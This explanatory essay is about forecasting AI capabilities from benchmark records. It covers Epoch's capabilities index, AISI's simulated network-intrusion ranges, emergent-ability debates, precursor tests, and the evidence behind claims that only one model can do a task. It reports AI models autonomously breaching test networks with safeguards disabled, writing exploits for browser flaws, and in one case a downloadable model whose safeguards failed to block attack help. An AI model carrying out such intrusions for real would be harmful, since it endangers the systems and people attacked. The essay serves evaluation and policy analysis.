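If 40 models have all failed a task, that record doesn't show whether they were equally incapable or each came a little closer than the one before. To distinguish these cases, we need scores that can show improvement.

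### Counting record scores

One test for exchangeability is to count how often a model scores higher than every earlier one. If order carries no information and there are no ties, each of the first k models is equally likely to be the best of them, so the kth sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records among n models is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, counting the first model as a record. This sum grows slowly, from 4.3 for 40 models to 6.3 for 300.

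Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 include 226 models released since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the series were exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the scores was equally likely, about six models would have set a record by scoring higher than all earlier ones. The real series has 18 records, counting at most one per release day. An exchangeable series would have that many about four times in a million.

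Epoch marks 23 models as the best of their kind on release. It keeps separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. Five of the 23 led only the non-reasoning list, when a reasoning model already had a higher score.

Some of the 18 records are doubtful because the scores are estimates. Epoch AI says it recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Another edition of Epoch AI's table had Fable 5 behind by 0.3 points, and the September data had it ahead by 0.8. But dropping the four records with margins of less than one point still leaves 14, more than twice the expected number.

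Epoch also leaves out many models, since it focuses on those that might be at the frontier and requires at least four benchmark results for each. Adding weak models would strengthen the conclusion, because they would lengthen the series without setting records. Even a series of 10,000 exchangeable models would have fewer than ten records on average, and it would take about 37 million models to expect 18.

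### New models that are not the best

The series is not exchangeable, but most new models don't set records. Of the 225 models that followed GPT-4, 17 (about 8%) set one. Many of the others were small, cheap versions or came from companies behind the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set all 18 records, and 13 of OpenAI's 42 models set one. A new budget model is therefore probably typical of the class, but a leading developer's new flagship may well not be.

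The 54 models that followed GPT-4 in Epoch's table all scored lower than it did, so Laplace's formula would have given the next model a 1.8% chance of beating it. The next release was Anthropic's Claude 3 family, and its largest model, Opus, scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-4. That margin is too small to prove that Opus was better, but within four months Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost four points above GPT-4.

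Most of those 54 models were much smaller than GPT-4 and had no realistic chance of succeeding, so their failures were weak evidence of what Anthropic's next flagship would do. A forecaster would have learned more from the scores of a few recent flagships, listed in order.

### Counting the steps a model completes

When every model has failed a task, testers can record how far each one got. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker has to steal data from a protected database by finding weaknesses, taking passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and a model gets credit for each milestone it reaches.

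To see why partial credit helps, suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure:

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

If testers run each of the models in the first two rows ten times, most likely neither will finish once. A yes-or-no record would then list both as failures, even though the second model gets more than twice as far.

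AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with eight earlier models. None of the eight finished the attack, even though 40 of their runs were allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts.

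Here is what different records would have suggested about a single run by the next model, using Laplace's formula for the first row and the equal-steps calculation for the next two:

| Evidence used | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| No finishes in 40 long runs | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps, assuming no improvement | 22% |
| An average of 22 steps, which nobody knew in advance | 46% |
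| Mythos Preview's actual result | 30% |

Under the assumptions behind the first row, the chance of three or more finishes in ten attempts was only about 1 in 170. Counting models instead of runs is less misleading. All eight models failed, which gives a 10% chance that the next one can finish, though this still doesn't take into account how far Opus 4.6 got.

The graded record does better, but the 22% is less reliable than it looks. Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten runs, and it finished none. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it could be bad luck, or the later steps could be harder than the earlier ones. A forecaster would want to know where each run stopped as well as the average. If all ten had stopped at the same step, the next model's chances would depend mainly on whether it could get past that step.

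AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Using the first checkpoint's results alone, Laplace's formula would have given each new run a 33% chance of finishing. That forecast is much better than 2.4%, but it could be made only after a model had succeeded.

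### Putting models in the right order

Release date is the simplest way to order a graded record, but it can mislead when companies are at different stages. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

Ordering models by general ability would not have prevented this mistake, because DeepSeek V4-Pro scores about two points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on Epoch's index. Like other benchmark scores, these two are open to doubt because developers can train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that companies that release downloadable models, such as DeepSeek, do this more aggressively.

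Even other hacking tests can rank models in the wrong order. AISI found that GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, was comparable to Opus 4.6 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On The Last Ones, it did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. A model may be able to carry out the individual techniques and still fail to complete a long attack. For a forecast about breaking into networks, partial results on a similar network are therefore better evidence than a release date or a general score.

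### The dispute over sudden abilities

Partial progress helps forecasters only if abilities develop gradually enough for tests to detect it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models did little better than chance and larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and argued that simply extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not predict such abilities.

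Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, a model that gets most of the digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth and much more predictable. They also found that larger test sets could detect low success rates that had looked like zero.

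This is a strong reply to the claim that abilities appear from nowhere, but dangerous abilities can still arrive suddenly. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps has not stolen the data. In the equal-steps calculation, raising the chance of passing each step from 90% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. Someone who cares only about stolen data would see a sudden jump, even though the improvement at each step is smooth.

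AISI's results show the same pattern. Average progress rose by less than 40%, from 16 steps to 22, while the number of completed attacks in ten attempts rose from zero to three. Wei and colleagues were right that no one could have predicted these completions from the pass rate alone. AISI had some warning from the step counts, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, because it had divided the attack into steps before any model could finish it.

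### How far recent forecasts have missed

Graded scores also let forecasters fit a trend and measure its errors. Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. All 13 models that set a record scored within about 2.2 points of the fitted line. That makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch fitted the line to those same 13 models.

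Epoch's line for the other models, which rises by 6 points a year, provides a harder test. It predicts a best score of about 134 for mid-December 2024, with a 90% range from 129 to 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out that week and scored 142.7. At 6 points a year, the frontier would have taken roughly another 16 months to reach that score. The comparison also favors the trend, because Epoch fitted the line to models released as late as February 2025.

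The trend failed because developers had started training models in a new way. This case supports the view that a new kind of system falls outside the old class. Anyone who knew that OpenAI was training models to reason had grounds to widen the range, but couldn't have calculated the eight-point gap from the old scores. The date of the change is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

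AISI's cybersecurity forecasts have also been too low. AISI estimates time horizons as METR does, but for cybersecurity tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

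AISI had checked that no single model was responsible for its estimate. Leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check is useful, but it only tests whether the past data are consistent, so it could not have shown that the next two models would be different. AISI does warn that the fitted curve is not a prediction.

AISI could not measure the size of the miss very well either. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not measure how far its ability extended beyond them.

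### A harder network

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. Its designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find, and they had added protections such as software that detects attacks automatically. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

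A forecaster who knew only that Sol had always failed on Zero Energy would have been badly wrong about both of its successors. But Sol had produced the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, so the model that failed on Zero Energy was already good at similar attacks. The earlier result was a reason to take its successor's chances seriously, though hardly a reason to predict 11 successes out of 11.

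The results also surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the network. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cybersecurity abilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year. These misses were all underestimates, but they don't prove that forecasts of dangerous abilities are usually too low, because surprising successes attract more attention than models that perform as expected.

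The test was also easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and there were no human defenders. The two Astra models' success is good evidence about attacks from such a starting position, but weaker evidence that they could break into a real company from outside.

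### Abilities that are supposed to come first

Developers need warning before a model can complete a dangerous task, so they often look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear earlier. If no current model has the precursor, they infer that the next model will probably not have the dangerous ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) challenges this inference.

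The precursor has to be a skill that the dangerous ability requires. We can reasonably expect a model to learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but for many abilities nobody knows the order. A model might also reach the dangerous result in a way that people wouldn't, without needing the skill that testers were watching for.

Even a necessary precursor may give too little warning. The precursor and the ability it precedes could depend on the same improvement and appear together, or the gap between them could be shorter than the time between tests. Mythos Preview shows that this gap can be small. Its first checkpoint could not finish AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, before Anthropic had released a successor.

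Cooling Tower shows another weakness of partial scores. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, before it reached the industrial systems, so AISI said its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking them. A graded test gives almost no evidence about the skills a model would have needed after the point where it stopped. Testers can partly fix this by starting some runs beyond the obstacle.

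Zero Energy may be a case of a missing precursor. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier networks. The earlier models may have lacked the ability, or they may have had it but not shown it, because those networks contained planted routes that models could follow without original research.

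Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should have to state and justify these assumptions, and that regulators should be able to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They add that forecasters have no established record of predicting such abilities and may have few generations of models in which to build one. AISI's later revisions support these doubts about accuracy, but they also show that forecasters are starting to build a record that others can check.

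A precursor can still be useful evidence without being necessary. Suppose a developer thinks its next model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. It also thinks the current model would show the precursor in 80% of the cases where the danger follows, and in 30% of the cases where it doesn't. If careful tests find no precursor, the chance of danger falls to about 7%. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the next model will be safe, and Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet justify figures like the 80%.

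### When the next model does not improve

People can also overestimate a new model by assuming that each one will do better than the last. In the year before March 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose by 0.3 points, less than its margin of error. Anyone who expected a clear successor to GPT-4 within six months would have been wrong, and the 54 weaker models would have been a better guide than confidence in rapid progress.

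Newer versions from the same company can also score lower. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, is about three points below Grok 4.20, which came out two months earlier. Google's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.6 points below the March version. The error ranges overlap in both cases, so the newer models may not be worse, but neither shows the improvement one would expect from a later release. Developers sometimes release a model because it is faster or cheaper, and then there is less reason to expect it to do something no earlier model could.

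The most recent scores in Epoch's September data are also slightly below trend. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and none of the next 20 models beat its score. By 13 August the trend line had reached 164.5, while the record was still 162.5. Two months is too short to call this a stall, especially since a much longer run of failures after GPT-4 eventually ended.

A model's success on one network can also lead to a wrong forecast about a harder one. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was the best model AISI had tested on The Last Ones, but it failed on Cooling Tower. Sol later led on The Last Ones and failed every time on Zero Energy. A forecaster could have done better by asking which steps on the new network had no counterpart on the old one, and being less confident that the model could complete those.

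## Judging a claim that one system can do what no other can

Suppose the 41st model breaks into the test network. Its developer might then claim three things, and a press release can easily run them together:

1. The model did it.
2. No other model has done it.
3. No other model could do it.

Outsiders can check the first claim by reading the logs and repeating the attack. The second depends on who else has tried and whether they would have told anyone. The third is also inferred from failures, in this case those of rival systems. No number of these failures can prove it, because a single success by a rival would refute it. The failures are also weak evidence unless testers tried as hard with the rivals as with the new model.

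Developers naturally try harder with their own models. Suppose two models each succeed on 10% of attempts. If a developer runs its own model 20 times and the rival once, there is a 79% chance that its own model succeeds at least once while the rival fails. Equal effort means the same number of attempts, the same budget, the same information about the task, and a harness that suits each model, since a better harness can turn a failure into a success.

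### Two problems out of 68

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) came close to this standard in mathematics. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He chose 68 that were still open, each important enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

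Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

There is little doubt that Astra did it. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in its coverage of ten earlier results from Astra. Bloom did this for the 18 statements that an AI had translated into Lean. Claims made without such checks have been wrong before. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that others had already published.

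The second claim also looks sound, because nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026. The third is much weaker, because a rival that fails 68 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.3% on problems like these, which is higher than Astra's own 2.9%.

Repeated attempts are more informative. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, for less than $300 each time. Each of its four rivals had tried each problem once. A rival with an even chance of solving each problem would fail both a quarter of the time, but four such rivals would all fail both only one time in 256. Astra was therefore very probably ahead of the group, though one of the four might still solve one of these problems on a second or third try.

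Adamczewski and Bloom also had to correct the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software calculated its costs at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 or more each. Astra had also solved a third problem, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that out of the score.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five of the 68. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The rivals had no extra attempts, so their failures are very weak evidence that only Astra could solve the other three problems.

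A rival might also have found a correct argument but failed to write it in Lean, since the test measures both skills together. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

The list of 68 unsolved problems has shrunk quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

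### When rivals get the same chance

Testers have sometimes gone back and tested rival systems fairly. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The problem came from Epoch AI's collection of open problems, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported that the same model solved none of them.

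Epoch then ran six other models on the problem, four times each, with one harness. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, so GPT-5.4 Pro, until then the only model known to have solved the problem, was not the only one that could. Three earlier models failed all four times. This is weak evidence that they can't solve it, because a model that solves the problem a quarter of the time would fail four times in a row about 32% of the time.

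Something similar may have happened with one of Astra's ten earlier results, a proof that nonsofic groups (a kind of algebraic structure) exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a report that Sol and Claude Fable later proved the same thing through their ordinary chat interfaces.

A rival system that succeeds after an announcement has some advantages, though. Its users know which problem to try and that an AI can solve it, and the model might look up the published proof unless they block its access to it. Its success shows that it can solve the problem once someone has pointed it out, but not that it could have chosen the right problem from hundreds.

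### An enzyme system that two groups found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction. Nobody has yet established what the biological system does.

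Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had used Claude for three years and shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

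Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

If Mestre is right about the dates, Claude was not first. That matters a great deal for scientific credit but much less for judging Claude's abilities, since finding the pattern unaided takes the same skill whether or not someone else has already found it. But if Mestre's findings did reach the training data, the first claim is also in doubt, because Claude may have repeated Mestre's discovery instead of finding the pattern itself.

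Someone could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's group made the discovery. If that model found the pattern, his notes could not be the source, but if it failed, the reason might only be that older models are weaker. Testing whether another AI could have done it would require giving another company's model the same database, instructions and computing time. Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts, so outsiders can't yet repeat the search precisely.

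### Repeating the Mythos finds

In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found many serious software flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic said the model had also independently written a working attack on another operating system, FreeBSD. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic let only about 50 organizations use the model because it considered Mythos too dangerous for the public.

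That decision made the third claim important, because keeping Mythos from the public would achieve little if models already on sale could do the same things. Several security companies therefore tried to reproduce Mythos's findings with other models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty piece of code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test, in which five models received the whole file and a plain request to find the flaw. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used a workflow that split the code into chunks for two models to review.

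| Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort: isolated code, with context and hints | All eight models found it | One model explained it fully, another partly |
| Semgrep: whole file, no hints | No model found it | No model found it |
| Vidoc Security: code in chunks | Both models found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

Semgrep's results come from *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester who reviewed the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in Semgrep's test but found it every time in Vidoc's, so the set-up matters a lot. An earlier model could therefore find this flaw, at least when the tester already knew there was one to find.

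Fort's test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw mentioned the kind of error involved. When he later gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three of them still reported a flaw in every run. A warning from a model that gives the same warning about safe code is no evidence of a flaw. Suppose one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model always spots it but also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe code. Someone who ran the model on 1,000 pieces would have to find the one real flaw among about 100 false alarms.

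Fort, whose company sells AI security software, replies that a good system around a cheap model can filter out such mistakes. He has some evidence. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a program for transferring data, and he says his company found six more after curl's developers had fixed that one. But the essay credits Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April 2026. So whether another system can match Mythos depends partly on whether "system" means a model alone or a model with specialized software around it.

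The evidence of a large lead is stronger for writing attacks than for finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which Anthropic gave two models five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 trials, and Opus 4.6 in two. On ExploitBench, a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, Mythos gained full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

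In both comparisons, the other models were given the same tasks as Mythos, so the results are good evidence that Mythos was well ahead of those two models. But another model might still do as well with more effort. GPT-5.5, for example, was much cheaper to run, so the same money would have paid for more attempts.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-2, an early example of a language model withheld by its developer, shows how temporary a lead can be. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but did not release the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had trained and released a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI may well have been the only developer with such a model in February, but others were clearly able to build one.

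OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not prove the delay was a mistake, since nobody could have known in February how people would use the model.

The best general-purpose models now lose their lead faster than that. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the median leader has held the top score for about seven weeks. If leads ended at a constant rate, only about 8% would last six months. Real leads are less regular. GPT-4, for example, kept the top score for almost a year. A model can also lead in one field and trail in another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, Astra led on mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering.

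Models that anyone can download take longer to catch up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not tune its set-up for the downloadable models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

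The UK and US institutes later tested Kimi K3, a newer downloadable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing attacks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them.

Mythos has lost at least part of its lead too. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that, in one narrow category of flaws, Mythos found 13.9% and the publicly available Opus 4.7 found 23.5%, with the same share of false alarms.

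For a developer deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model, the gap of four to seven months usually matters more than the seven weeks. A rival company that catches up can also restrict access, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Those four to seven months are roughly how long defenders have to fix the flaws the new model can find.

### From an announcement to a probability

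Suppose a company announces that its model has done something no model had done before. We previously thought there was a 10% chance that the model could do it, which is odds of 1 to 9. Companies are sometimes mistaken or exaggerate, so suppose the announcement is only three times as likely if the model can do it as if it can't. The odds then rise to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

An independent group then repeats the test and gets the same result. If this result is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 60 to 9, a probability of 87%. If the group had reused the company's scoring software, any error in that software would affect both results. The second result might then be only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability would rise to 40%.

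The 87% applies only to the first claim. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no other model has done it, given that this one did, and a 30% chance that no other model could, given that none has. The probabilities of the three claims are then 87%, 52% and 16%. These figures are invented, but with any figures each claim would be at most as probable as the one before it. The third can't be more probable than the second, because a model that has done something can do it.

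A replication that tests only the announced model hardly changes the 30%. To raise it much, testers would have to give the strongest competing systems the same opportunity and find that they fail.

### Acting before proof

A developer may have to decide what to do with a model while the probability is still 10% or 25%. It could make the mistake of releasing a dangerous model or of restricting a harmless one. Suppose the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second, as it was for Kaur's regulator.

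If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of 100p, and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Restricting it has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. At 10%, the expected loss is 10 units for releasing the model and 0.9 for restricting it. The developer should therefore restrict the model even before the announcement in the example, while still thinking it is probably harmless.

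How probable the claim must be to justify a precaution depends on the precaution. If running unneeded tests is a thousandth as bad as missing a danger, extra tests are worthwhile when the probability is above about 0.1%. If needlessly cancelling the release is a tenth as bad as missing a danger, cancelling is worthwhile only above about 9%. A developer can reasonably start testing at once and wait for better evidence before cancelling anything.

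The second and third claims matter because the calculation assumes that restricting the model prevents all of the harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking how much risk a model adds beyond the tools attackers already have. If there is a 90% chance that attackers can already use something just as good, withholding the new model prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. The threshold then rises from about 1% to about 9%.

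A false alarm can also do more harm than it appears to. Fort argues that limiting access to Mythos could put an important means of defence in the hands of one company. A decision to restrict access should take into account any flaws that go unfixed because defenders can't use the model.

### What "cannot rule out" means

When OpenAI began to suspect that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, it said only that it could not rule this out, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

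Neither company claimed that its model had definitely reached the dangerous level. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability above 1% was enough to justify OpenAI's pause. The company later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the precaution was right. But one correct alarm doesn't show how many others would be false.

Critics are right that nobody can rule out a dangerous ability if that means reducing its probability to zero, since there is always another prompt or harness to try. But that standard would justify restricting every model forever.

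With a threshold of 1%, however, a developer can often meet the standard. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that a model has the ability, and a model without it always fails the test. If a model with the ability would fail no more than one time in 11, a failure lowers the probability to 1% or less. Good testers might achieve that reliability for a model far below the dangerous level. They may not have a test reliable enough to clear a model as strong as Astra, which should start from a higher probability.

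A second objection is that companies may like saying "cannot rule out" because it makes their models sound powerful. Some critics called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos a marketing stunt. A warning is more believable when the company gives something up, as OpenAI did when it paused work. It would also help if companies stated in advance what probability they would accept and which test results would bring a model below it. Outsiders could then see whether a model could meet the standard and whether the company dropped its precautions when one did.
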